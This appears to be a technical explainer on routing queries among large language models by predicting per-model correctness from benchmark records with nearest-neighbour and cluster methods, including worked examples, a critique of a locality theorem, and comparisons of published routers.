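# Predicting Which Language Model Will Answer Correctly from Benchmark Records and Nearest Neighbours

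## The problem and the benchmark records it starts from

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Thousands are now available. Some are free to download, others run only on their maker's servers for a fee, and they differ in size, price and the kinds of question they answer correctly. Developers compare them with benchmarks, which are collections of test questions with reference answers. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) defines routing as selecting the most suitable model from a discrete pool for a given query. The rule that makes the selection is called a router. One simple kind of router finds the benchmark questions most similar to a new query and picks the model that answered the most of them correctly. *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues,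 2023) sets out this method for language models.

An insurer might have 5,000 questions from its claims staff and want to know which of eighteen models will answer the most correctly. The questions are unlabelled, meaning nobody has written down the correct answers. The insurer could pay experts to answer a few hundred of them and test all eighteen models against those answers, but this takes time and money and has to be repeated for every new kind of question. It could instead use the model that leads a public ranking, which is free, but the ranking averages over subjects unrelated to insurance. Benchmark records are useful because somebody has already paid to run the models and grade their answers. The insurer only needs to work out which parts of the records resemble its own questions.

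The choice of model matters only for queries that some models answer correctly and others do not. In *LLM Router* (2026), 24.3 percent of the questions were answered correctly by every model in a pool of frontier models and 14.2 percent by none, so the choice of model decided the result on the other 61.5 percent. This share depends heavily on the pool, and was 34.7 percent for a mixed pool in the same paper.

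### One model for the dataset, or one for each query

A dataset, here, is a set of queries of one kind, such as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The insurer's 5,000 questions form a dataset too, though an unlabelled one. Write y(x, m) = 1 if model m's answer to query x was good enough, and 0 if not. If the insurer wants a single model for all its questions, it wants the model with the highest true accuracy on the dataset d:

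S̃(m, d) = (1/n) · Σᵢ y(xᵢ, m)

where n is the number of queries. If it is willing to switch models from one question to the next, it wants, for each query x, some model with y(x, m) = 1. Nobody knows these labels in advance. The router therefore replaces each y(x, m) with an estimate, g_m(x), of the probability that model m will answer x correctly. This estimate is the correctness predictor, and it uses the text of the query and nothing else about it.

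Choosing one model for the whole dataset relies on the average of thousands of predictions, so errors on single queries can cancel out unless they systematically favour one model. The insurer also has only one model to buy, test and maintain. Choosing a model for each query loses the benefit of averaging, and every wrong prediction can send a question to the wrong model. But it can exploit differences within the dataset, where one model handles the policy wording better and another the arithmetic. Shnitzer and colleagues chose one model per dataset on 29 datasets from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a large public benchmark from Stanford University), and one model per query on MixInstruct, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks.

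### From benchmark results to correctness labels

The labels y(x, m) come from ordinary benchmark grading. Each query x has a reference answer r, and model m produces a response o. A metric, which may differ between datasets, compares o with r and returns a score f. The label is 1 if f exceeds the dataset's threshold η_d, and 0 otherwise.

For a multiple-choice question with reference answer C, the metric gives 1 to a response of C and 0 to anything else, so the score serves as the label without a threshold. *Fly-Swat or Cannon?* (Šakota, Peyrard and West, 2023) used only datasets with binary scores like this. Some required an exact match with the reference, others ignored differences in capitalisation, spacing, punctuation and articles, and one maths dataset, MATH, accepted any mathematically equivalent expression.

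Summaries and open-ended instructions are harder to label as correct or wrong because their metrics return a number on a scale. ROUGE, for example, scores a summary from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference. With a threshold of 0.4, a summary that scores 0.45 counts as correct and one that scores 0.38 counts as wrong. Someone has to choose the threshold, and if nearly every model clears it, or nearly none does, the labels carry almost no information about which model is better. Shnitzer and colleagues argue that thresholds make it possible to pool datasets whose metrics and difficulty differ, but they used the raw scores on MixInstruct.

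*RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative rule for metrics of this kind, giving a model a 1 if its score is at least 95 percent of the best score any model in the pool reached on the query. Under this rule, at least one model always earns a 1, even on a query that every model handled badly, and adding a stronger model to the pool can change another model's 1 to a 0. A fixed threshold has neither property, so it suits a router whose users care whether the answer is good, not only whether it beats the alternatives.

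Right-or-wrong grading also produces ties, which is why the method uses a separate predictor for each model. In *Routeability Before Routing*, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) scored 66 models on several benchmarks and counted how many shared the top score on each query. On the median query in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 55 percent of the models (36 of them) tied for best. The figure was 76 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 36 percent on the maths benchmark Omni-MATH, which had five possible scores instead of two. If a developer trains a router to predict a single winner for each query and breaks ties at random, a router that picks one of 36 tied models loses no accuracy but matches the winner label only one time in 36, so the label is mostly noise. Predicting whether each model will be right avoids this problem, because the answer for one model doesn't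 depend on how many others are right.

In y(x, m), m stands for a model's trained weights and the way they are used. Shnitzer and colleagues, for example, count the same model with a different prompting strategy as a different model. These choices can change scores greatly. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8, and Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, trace the difference to the software that ran the test. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. Twelve models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable set-ups, which varied the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the way of reading off the answer. One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31 to 89 percent. Four of the twelve came first under at least one set-up,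 but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places, and the other two led once each, by one question and by three.

In Parupudi's test, the order of the options did the least damage and the scoring method did the most. The scoring method determines whether the grader reads the answer from the model's generated text or takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. So a record describes a model together with its prompt and its grader. If the insurer plans to use a model with its own long prompt, that model's benchmark record under a bare prompt is evidence about a similar but different system. Šakota and colleagues point out that the behaviour of models such as GPT-4 has changed over time, so a label from last year may describe a version no longer available under that name. A label from a single run also depends partly on chance, since a model may get a question right on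 one run and wrong on the next.

### What an average leaves out

Most benchmark reports only average each model's scores over queries and datasets and rank the models by the result. The table below shows the information lost by averaging, using invented labels for three models on six benchmark queries, three from a maths dataset and three from a dataset about contracts.

| Query | Dataset | Model A | Model B | Model C |
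|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maths | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Maths | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Maths | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Contracts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Contracts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Contracts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy on maths | | 2/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| Accuracy on contracts | | 2/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model A has the highest average but is not the best model on either dataset. B and C would tie in a ranking, although they have no correct answer in common. C is the best choice for contract questions, but the averages don't show this.

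Model A is the best model on average, meaning the single model with the highest mean accuracy over the benchmark datasets. It is the baseline a router must beat, because a user can find it without any router. Two hypothetical choosers give the upper limits. The dataset oracle picks the most accurate model for each dataset. The query oracle picks, for each query, a model that answered it correctly, if one exists. Both need the labels, so nobody can use either in practice. In the table, both score six out of six, against four for model A. The two oracles would score differently if B got query 2 wrong. B would then score 2/3 on maths, level with A, and the dataset oracle would drop to five out of six. The query oracle would still score six, because it could send query 2 to A and query 3 to B.

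Real records have the same structure, with smaller gaps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, ran thirteen leading models of 2025 on ten datasets. GPT-5 was the best on average, with a plain mean of 65.6 percent, and it led or tied for the lead on seven of the ten datasets. But on SWE-Bench, where models repair real software projects, it scored 15.8 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 34.6. A dataset oracle would average 68.8 percent across the ten, and more than half of its advantage over GPT-5 comes from SWE-Bench. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), where each pairing of a model with a prompt counts as one candidate, the dataset oracle scores 0.796, against 0.776 for the best fixed candidate. A gain of two or three points is worth having, but it is small enough that a careless router could lose it.

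The baseline is the best single model, but papers choose it differently. Li and colleagues use the test results to choose it, while Lu and colleagues choose it on training queries and then score it on others. The insurer can only use the second method, because it must choose a model before seeing how any of them performs on the claims questions. Choosing with the test results makes the baseline slightly harder to beat.

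The gap between the query oracle and the best single model can overstate how much a better router could gain, because some of it may come from chance successes that no router could predict. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) shows that this gap equals the probability that the best single model fails on a query while some other model in the pool succeeds. For eight small models, the gap was 9.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and 30.7 points on MMLU. These figures are rough because the samples held only 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, and the 95 percent interval for ARC-Challenge runs from 1.6 to 18.1 points. To see how chance can widen the gap, suppose two models each answer half of a set of queries correctly, independently of each other, and nothing in a query's wording hints at which will succeed. The query oracle scores 75 percent, but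 a router that has only the query scores 50 percent. In the paper's notation, Z is everything the router has to go on, and R_m is 1 when model m is right and 0 otherwise. The best possible router reaches E[max_m P(R_m = 1 | Z)], which can never exceed the query oracle's E[max_m R_m] and can be far below it.

All of this requires the individual labels. The HELM records that Shnitzer and colleagues used cover 18 models and 9,946 queries, which makes 179,028 labels. A ranking reduces these to one average per model. The two highest averages, 0.688 and 0.687, belong to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The version with 0.688 was the most accurate model on only about a fifth of the 29 datasets.

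Huang and colleagues assembled more than 200 million records from over 8,500 models on 12 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues are building a public repository that already covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but the results arrive in 31 formats, and records for single queries are optional because many sources publish only totals. Producing new records is expensive. Li and colleagues spent about $2,800 on paid models and used 1,000 GPU-hours to collect roughly 390,000 graded answers. A router built from existing records avoids this expense.

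### Neighbours, calibration and distribution shift

To use the records, a router needs to measure how similar a new query is to an old one. A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them when they are drawn as arrows from a common origin. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The k nearest neighbours (kNN) of a query are the k benchmark queries at the smallest distance from it. The router uses the share of these that model m answered correctly as g_m(x).

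Whether to trust such a probability depends on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated predictor gives a model a probability of 0.8, the model answers correctly about 80 percent of the time. To check calibration, Šakota and colleagues sorted their predictions into bins of equal width and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of correct answers. Calibration matters most when the router averages probabilities over a dataset. A predictor that overestimates one model's probability by ten percentage points on every query will rank that model too high, and averaging over more queries will not remove the error.

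A predictor may be well calibrated on queries like those in its records and badly calibrated on others. Distribution shift is the difference between the queries in the benchmark records and those the router receives in use. Test queries from the same datasets as the records are in-distribution and usually have close neighbours. The insurer's questions come from no benchmark, so even their nearest neighbours may be far away. To imitate this situation, researchers test the router on a held-out dataset, which is one they have removed from the records.

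### Choosing before any model has answered

In 1976 John Rice described the problem of choosing the algorithm that will perform best on each instance of a computational task, using measurable features of the instance. Lu and colleagues place language model routing in this tradition, where the best model on average is called the "single best solver" and the query oracle the "virtual best solver". They also note that features and performance records tend to be stable in the older setting, whereas a language model router must work from the meaning of a text. In routing, scores also contain many ties, and the make-up of the pool can matter more than the router.

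Two groups turned to benchmark records for language models within weeks of each other in 2023. In August, Šakota and colleagues trained a small neural network on the raw HELM runs of four OpenAI models on 14 datasets. Given a query and a marker for one of the models, the network predicts the probability that this model will succeed. They wanted to save money by sending easy queries to cheap models. Shnitzer and colleagues followed on 27 September with work that used the neighbour lookup instead of a trained network, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shifts. They focused on picking the most accurate model for a dataset unlike anything in the records, where the predictor is often wrong. In their tests, the router slightly outperformed the model that was best on average.

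Both methods choose a model before any model in the pool has answered the query. In much of the earlier work, every model answered the query, and a separate ranking model compared the answers and kept the best one. Cascades fall between the two, calling models one at a time until a scoring model accepts an answer. The survey *Doing More with Less* (2025) divides the approaches into pre-generation and post-generation routing, and *IntroLM* (2026) likewise sorts them by whether quality is estimated before or after the model runs.

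The difference in model calls grows with the number of models in the pool. On MixInstruct, which has eleven models, the ranking methods needed eleven calls per query, while the method of Shnitzer and colleagues needed two, one to the text encoder and one to the model it chose. For the insurer, ranking would mean generating 90,000 answers to 5,000 questions and discarding 85,000 of them. Scoring each response by the probability its own model assigns to it takes less computation, but still requires running every model on every query.

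The money spent on ranking methods buys the models' actual answers, which can reveal mistakes that nothing in the question would have predicted. Shihab and colleagues therefore treat signals from the models' responses as belonging to a separate cost regime, and comparing the two kinds of method on accuracy alone leaves out most of what the user is paying for.

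## How nearest neighbours predict correctness for one query

The lookup is prepared once and then runs for every new question. To prepare it, the router's owner passes every benchmark query through a text encoder and stores the embeddings beside the correctness labels, without training anything. Shnitzer and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, a publicly available encoder that turns a text into 768 numbers. Their HELM records become a table of 9,946 rows, each holding one query's embedding and eighteen labels, one per model.

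When a new query x arrives, the router does four things:

1. It runs the same encoder on x.
2. It computes the cosine distance from x to every stored embedding.
3. It keeps the k benchmark queries at the smallest distances. Call this set N_k(x).
4. For each model, it averages the labels of those k queries.

The result of the last step is the correctness predictor:

g_m(x) = (1/k) · Σ y(e, m), summed over the queries e in N_k(x)

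The router then picks the model with the highest g_m(x). It needs only one search per query, because N_k(x) is the same for every model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RouteAlign*, timed a plain kNN router at about 20 milliseconds per query.

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer asks whether a policy that excludes gradual damage covers a pipe that leaked for three weeks. The table shows the five benchmark queries nearest to this question, with invented distances and correctness labels for a pool of three models.

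| Neighbour | Cosine distance | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g_m(x) | | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The router sends the question to model C. The distances are used only to choose the five neighbours, so the neighbour at 0.33 counts as much as the one at 0.18. If all five had been at a distance of 0.9, with the same labels, the estimates would have been the same. The estimates therefore don't show when a query resembles none of the records.

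### Choosing k

With k = 5, a prediction can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Some of the eighteen models will therefore tie, and the router needs a rule for ties at the top, such as preferring the model with the best overall average.

Sampling error is the bigger problem. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering questions of this kind correctly. The average of k independent labels then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / k), which is 0.20 for k = 5, 0.14 for k = 10 and 0.05 for k = 100. With five neighbours, an estimate of 0.4 or 1.0 would not be unusual.

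With few neighbours, comparisons between models are also noisy. If two models have true chances of 0.8 and 0.6 of answering correctly, a large gap for real pools, then with five neighbours and independent labels the worse model scores higher on 14 percent of queries and ties on another 21 percent. With 100 neighbours, it ties or scores higher on about one query in a thousand. Small k does more harm in bigger pools, because the router picks the highest of many noisy estimates. If eighteen models all had a true chance of 0.6, at least one would score five out of five on 77 percent of queries by luck. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes these comparisons somewhat less noisy than in the independent case.

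A larger k makes the estimate steadier, but the extra neighbours are less similar to the query. Eleven of the 29 HELM datasets hold only 40 queries each. One of them, on terms of service, might be the closest match in the records to the insurer's questions about policy wording. With k = 100, at least 60 of the 100 neighbours would come from other datasets, so the estimate would mostly reflect how well the models answer other kinds of question. With k = 9,946, the neighbours include every query in the records, so each model's estimate is always its overall average and the router always picks the same model.

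Increasing k reduces noise but brings in less similar queries, so the best value depends on how densely the records cover the queries. Shnitzer and colleagues used k = 5 on HELM and k = 10 on MixInstruct, where the test queries come from the same datasets as the records. On MixInstruct they averaged BERTScore, a graded measure of how closely a response matches its reference, instead of yes-or-no labels, and their results barely changed for k from 5 to 100. This is probably because MixInstruct has 100,000 queries in its records, ten times as many as HELM, so the hundredth neighbour can still be close. A graded score also gives more information per neighbour than a 0 or a 1, which likely helped.

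Later work has mostly used more neighbours. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) compared 10 neighbours with 100 and found 100 better in most tests. Zhao and colleagues used 150 neighbours from records of 8,710 queries and gave more weight to the nearer ones.

A developer can also choose k by trial. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) held back some benchmark queries, routed them with several values of k, and kept the value that gave the best results across a range of budgets. But the held-back queries come from the same datasets as the rest, so the chosen k may not suit the insurer, whose questions have fewer close neighbours.

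### Averaging scores or counting votes

The formula above scores every model separately. A router can instead let each neighbour vote for the one model that did best on it, and pick the model with the most votes. Li sets out both rules in a form that includes price. Under averaging, the router estimates each model's score ŝ and cost ĉ from the neighbours and picks the model with the highest

û(x, m) = ŝ(x, m) − λ · ĉ(x, m)

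where λ, the cost penalty, is the weight on price. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts. Under voting, the router computes the same difference for each neighbour from its recorded score and cost, and the neighbour votes for whichever model has the highest value.

The two rules can give very different results. In the worked example, suppose A is the cheapest model and C the most expensive, and λ is so small that price only breaks ties. Neighbours 1, 2 and 4 vote for A, neighbour 3 for B and neighbour 5 for C. A wins with three votes, even though it answered only three of the five questions correctly and C answered four. Each neighbour votes only for the cheapest model that was right, so C gets no credit for the three questions that a cheaper model also answered correctly.

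Yes-or-no labels leave many models tied. Similar models can also split the vote. For example, the two versions of Llama 2 70B in the HELM pool would often be right on the same questions, so they would share the votes that either would have won alone.

Voting has an advantage with graded metrics. A neighbour on which the models' scores range widely can dominate an average, but under voting it counts the same as any other. This advantage doesn't apply to yes-or-no labels, because every neighbour already has the same range.

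Zhao and colleagues compared routers on the LLMRouterBench records, with thirteen models. A kNN router that predicts a single winner scored 55.6 percent, averaged over ten datasets, while three retrieval routers that estimate each model's performance separately scored between 60.1 and 60.7 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a single winner, because that router also chose cheaper models, spending about $35 on answers against $56 to $59 for the other three.

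Averaging also gives the owner better control over spending. Li tested routers that pick a winner directly, using three settings of λ, and found that accuracy and cost often did not change steadily from one setting to the next. Li therefore recommends predicting scores and costs separately.

### Clusters in place of neighbours

A new model has no labels, so the average can't include it until somebody runs it on the benchmark queries. For the insurer, adding a nineteenth model to the HELM records would mean generating and grading 9,946 answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues at Google designed a variant that needs far fewer, which later papers call UniRoute. It replaces each query's neighbours with fixed clusters.

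To build the clusters, the owner embeds a large set of training queries, which need no labels, and runs the K-means algorithm on them. K-means places K centre points so that queries lie close to their nearest centre, and each centre defines one cluster. The owner then takes a much smaller set of labelled queries, the validation set, and assigns each to the cluster with the nearest centre. Every model in the pool answers the validation queries, and its error rate in cluster j is

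Ψ_j(m) = (wrong answers by m in cluster j) / (validation queries in cluster j)

When a new query arrives, the router finds its cluster j and picks the model with the lowest Ψ_j(m) + λ · c(m), where c(m) is the model's cost. In the earlier notation, g_m(x) = 1 − Ψ_j(m), where j is the cluster that contains x. With K = 1, every query falls into the same cluster, so the router always picks the same model, as it does when k equals the number of records.

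To add a model, the owner only has to run it on the validation queries and compute K error rates. In tests by Jitkrittum and colleagues, the validation set was 10 percent of the data and the training set 60 percent. The original models had labels on both sets, so a new model needed answers to a seventh as many queries. The researchers routed among models that had played no part in building the clusters, including a third of the 112 models in the EmbedLLM collection. The cluster router gave the best trade-off between quality and cost in most cases, and on EmbedLLM it nearly matched a router trained on labels from every model.

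Plain kNN did worse than clustering in these tests. Jitkrittum and colleagues attribute this mostly to the data available to it. A new model has labels only on the validation set, so kNN has to find its neighbours there, whereas the clusters are built from the training queries. This is plausible, but the tuning may also have hurt kNN. They chose k by looking up neighbours in the training set, which is six times as large, and the same k may include queries that are too dissimilar when the neighbours come from the validation set. They tuned the number of clusters with a similar mismatch, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the tuning explains.

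Unlike a query's nearest neighbours, a cluster is not centred on the query, so a query near the edge gets the average of queries that may lie mostly on the far side of the cluster. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the cluster router's error rate exceeds that of the best possible router by at most twice the expected gap between a model's chance of error on a query and its error rate in that query's cluster, taking the largest expected gap over models and clusters. (The factor of two appears in the proof but not in the statement of the result.) Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of questions about policy wording and premium calculations, and a model gets 90 percent of the wording questions and 30 percent of the calculations right. Its cluster accuracy is 60 percent, which is off by 30 points for every query.

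A neighbour lookup with a trained component can also handle new models without refitting, provided the records are kept up to date. Zhao and colleagues fitted a scoring rule that combines neighbour estimates with other measurements of each model, using a pool of seven models. They then kept the rule fixed as they expanded the pool to twelve and replaced one model with a newer version. Each new model only had to answer the reference queries. Average accuracy rose from 60.4 to 68.6 percent, and the method beat three other routers at every stage.

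### Locality, and how many records it takes

Both neighbours and clusters rely on the assumption that a model performs similarly on similar queries. Li calls this δ-locality. Let u(x, m) be the utility of model m on query x, meaning its score minus λ times its cost, and let d(x₁, x₂) be the distance between two embeddings. Model performance is δ-local if

d(x₁, x₂) < δ implies |u(x₁, m) − u(x₂, m)| < ε(δ)

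for any two queries, where ε(δ) increases with δ and is 0 at δ = 0. In words, if two queries lie within δ of each other, a model's utility on them can differ by at most ε.

Li uses this assumption to argue that kNN routers need less data than neural networks. The proof covers the space of embeddings with small balls of radius δ/2. If every ball contains at least k benchmark queries, then any new query has k neighbours within δ. Averaging over them gives an estimate û within ε of the true utility for every model. The router picks the model with the highest estimate, so

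u(chosen) > û(chosen) − ε ≥ û(best) − ε > u(best) − 2ε

and the chosen model is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

The number of balls grows as 1/δ^D, where D is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. D can be far smaller than 768, the length of each embedding. By Li's theorem, the required number of benchmark queries is therefore on the order of (C/δ^D) · log(1/α), where C is a constant that depends on the space and α is the probability that the guarantee fails. By the same theorem, a neural network with L layers requires at least on the order of L/ε(δ)² queries.

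Li concludes that kNN needs significantly fewer queries when D is low and ε falls quickly with δ. The numbers below, which set the constant to 1 and leave out the logarithm, show how low D has to be.

| Intrinsic dimension | Queries needed for δ = 0.1 | δ that 10,000 queries can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.40 |

In ten dimensions, δ = 0.1 requires about 10¹⁰ benchmark queries. HELM has 9,946, which could only guarantee neighbours within a distance of about 0.4, farther than the most distant query in the worked example, at 0.33. The full proof requires even more queries, at least 2kN, where N is the number of balls and k is at least 4 ln(1/α) + 4 ln N. For ten dimensions and α = 0.05, k is 104 and the total is about two trillion queries.

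The comparison with neural networks doesn't hold up either. Suppose ε(δ) = δ, so that a model's performance drifts in proportion to distance. For a three-layer network and an error of 0.1, the theorem's minimum is about 300 queries, against ten billion for kNN in ten dimensions. At this error, the formulas favour kNN only up to about two and a half dimensions. A faster-shrinking ε can't rescue the argument. If differences in performance shrank as the square of the distance, one could walk from any query to any other in n small steps, each changing performance by about 1/n², for a total of about 1/n. With enough steps the total vanishes, so the model would perform equally well everywhere and there would be nothing to route. (This holds when the embeddings form one connected region. Separate islands of queries escape it.)

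The theorem's figure for how many examples a network needs is also unreliable, because the proof takes it from results on how many are enough for a network to learn and then treats it as the minimum. An earlier line of the proof has a larger expression, but in ten dimensions with three layers it grows as 1/ε to the power 5.3, still well below kNN's 1/δ to the power 10. This doesn't show that networks need fewer queries than kNN in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect kNN to need fewer, so the case for kNN has to rest on experiments.

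### What locality requires of yes-or-no labels

Li's evidence for locality is a plot in which two prompts' model scores agree less, on average, as the distance between their embeddings grows. The definition, however, covers every pair of queries, and this difference matters a great deal with yes-or-no labels. If cost is ignored, u is just the label, so when a model gets one query right and a close neighbour wrong, their utilities differ by 1, the largest difference possible. ε(δ) can therefore be below 1 only if any two queries within δ of each other have the same label for every model. In the worked example, models A and C each have both a 0 and a 1 among five neighbours. A model can also multiply 17 by 24 correctly and then fail on 17 by 26, which makes it doubtful that its right and wrong answers fall into neat regions.

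The natural fix is to treat u as the probability that the model answers correctly, which can vary smoothly even when the labels change abruptly. But the proof averages the neighbours' true utilities, and a router has only their labels. Each label is a single noisy draw from its probability, so the sampling error from the choice of k adds to ε. Keeping that error within 0.1 for one model on 95 percent of queries can take about 100 neighbours, all within δ. The bound for the cluster router has a similar weakness. If each answer is either right or wrong and a model's error rate in a cluster is 0.3, the average gap between query and cluster is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The bound doubles this gap, allowing an excess error rate of 84 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

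A router can still work where these guarantees fail, because it only has to rank the best model first. If that model's true probability of answering correctly is more than 2ε above every other model's, errors of up to ε in each estimate can't change the choice. Benchmark queries also often cluster by dataset, whereas the proof assumes they spread evenly through the embedding space. A new question from a dataset already in the records may have hundreds of near neighbours, and a model's average score on them will be close to its accuracy on that dataset. This doesn't apply to the insurer's questions, because they don't come from a dataset in the records.

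## How well neighbours predict on familiar kinds of query

Most tests of kNN routers use in-distribution queries. A researcher splits the queries in a set of benchmark records at random, lets the router search one part and tests it on the other. These tests would match the insurer's situation if it had already graded each model's answers to a few thousand of its own claims questions and wanted to route new ones. It has no such graded answers yet, and neighbours predict less well on datasets missing from the records.

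### kNN against trained routers

Li compared kNN with trained routers that ranged from linear regression to networks with attention, all using the same embeddings. Li randomly assigned 70 percent of the queries to training, 10 percent to tuning and 20 percent to testing. To score a router, Li varied the cost penalty λ, plotted the average quality of the chosen answers against their cost, and measured the area under the best points, scaled so that the maximum is 100. A score of 52.68 therefore measures answer quality across the whole range of budgets, not the percentage of answers that were right.

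Averaged over the text benchmarks, the query oracle scored 64.91 and random choice 40.35. A linear model, which predicts each language model's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, scored 53.14. kNN with k = 100 scored 52.68 and a neural network 51.71. All three routers got about halfway from random choice to the oracle, and the differences between them are small compared with the roughly 12 points separating them from the oracle. On text, the scores support only the claim that kNN matches the learned routers, although Li's subtitle is *When Simple KNN Beats Complex Learned Routers*.

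On questions about images, kNN with k = 100 scored highest of twelve routers, at 72.12 against 71.68 for the linear model. This result depended on averaging the neighbours' scores. When Li used a vote among the neighbours instead, and measured the utility of the chosen answers on a separate scale, the same router came last, at 51.44 against 58.17 for the best.

Voting hurt kNN on text too, especially when price carried the most weight. On OpenAI's models in AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following tasks, the two kNN routers scored 24.83 and 21.41, while every other router scored at least 45.91. The information lost in the winner labels can't fully explain this gap, because the trained routers learned from the same kind of label.

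Li's reference points are the oracle and random choice, so these scores don't show whether any router beat the best model on average.

### Twenty-one routers on five benchmarks

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *The Routing Plateau*. They tested 21 routers: 18 methods that other researchers proposed between 2023 and 2026, plus kNN, K-means clustering and a small neural network. They combined the methods with six text encoders, tuned each combination on validation queries, and tested them all on the same test queries. Four of the five benchmarks were public collections of routing records. The researchers built the fifth, Nine-by-30k, by running nine models on questions from 57 datasets.

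The table gives accuracy at λ = 0, averaged over the encoders. Accuracy here means the average score of the chosen answers, and some datasets give partial credit.

| Benchmark | Models in pool | kNN (%) | Best router (%) | Gap from best router to query oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39 | 80.39 (kNN) | 11.3 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.36 | 68.38 | 14.3 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.16 | 67.51 | 30.5 |
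| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.08 | 82.12 | 12.7 |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.78 | 86.85 | 11.1 |

Over the five benchmarks, kNN averaged 76.95 percent and the best method, a trained router named Zooter, averaged 77.01. The top five methods on each benchmark differed by 0.22 points on average. To see whether such gaps could be chance, the researchers redrew the test queries at random 10,000 times and recalculated the differences. None of the gaps they could test among the top five was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

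They call this common level the routing plateau. On each benchmark, even the best combination of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the query oracle. The weakest of the 21 methods fell short of the plateau, averaging 66.12 percent, so a complicated router can do much worse than kNN.

The choice of encoder made little difference to accuracy. For a typical method, the standard deviation across the six encoders was 0.07 to 0.65 points, depending on the benchmark. Li also found only a small gain from a stronger encoder, which raised kNN's score on RouterBench from 77.22 to 77.71.

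Lu, Zhang and colleagues also ranked sixteen of the routers by a weighted difference between accuracy and cost. On R2-Bench, kNN came first at every weight they tried. On RouterBench, it led on accuracy alone but fell to eleventh when accuracy had a weight of 0.8 and cost 0.2. K-means clustering came first at those weights, so an owner who cares about price has reason to test both.

### What the routers gain over a single model

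The query oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points across the five benchmarks. The gap was largest on EmbedLLM, where the best router scored 30.5 points below the oracle, and so about 6.7 points above the best single model.

On RouterBench, kNN gained almost nothing. Two of the trained routers scored exactly 80.27 percent with several different encoders, as they would if they sent every query to the same model. That score is 11.4 points below the oracle, so it is almost certainly the accuracy of the best single model. kNN scored 80.39 percent, which is 0.12 points higher, or about 13 more correct answers in 10,950.

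Lu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to routers learning mostly which models are strong overall and little about which model will answer a particular question correctly. A router that knew only which models are strong overall would send every query to the strongest one and gain nothing over it. This describes RouterBench well, but on EmbedLLM the routers beat the best single model by 6.7 points, so they must have learned something more.

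### Concordance

Accuracy depends only on the model the router ranks first, while concordance measures the whole ranking. For each query, it covers every pair of models in which one answered correctly and the other didn't. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the router gave the correct model the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

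In the earlier example of the leaking pipe, the router estimated 0.6 for model A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C. Suppose B and C answer correctly and A does not. The router correctly ranked C above A but wrongly ranked A above B, so concordance on this query is 0.5. The router still gets the question right because it chose C.

kNN's concordance ranged from 0.665 on Nine-by-30k to 0.887 on R2-Bench. Lu, Zhang and colleagues compared it with eleven other routers, and none beat it by more than 0.006 on any benchmark. So kNN was about as good as the trained routers at ranking the whole pool, as well as at picking a winner.

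A high concordance doesn't guarantee a small gap to the oracle. R2-Bench and Nine-by-30k differ by 0.22 in concordance, but their gaps differ by less than two points. One reason is that concordance pools pairs from all queries, and a query on which the models split evenly contributes the most pairs. With nine models, a query that four answer correctly yields 20 pairs, while a query that only one answers correctly yields 8. A router can therefore reach a high concordance by ranking strong models above weak ones and still miss nearly every question that only an unusual model can answer.

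### Where the failures fall

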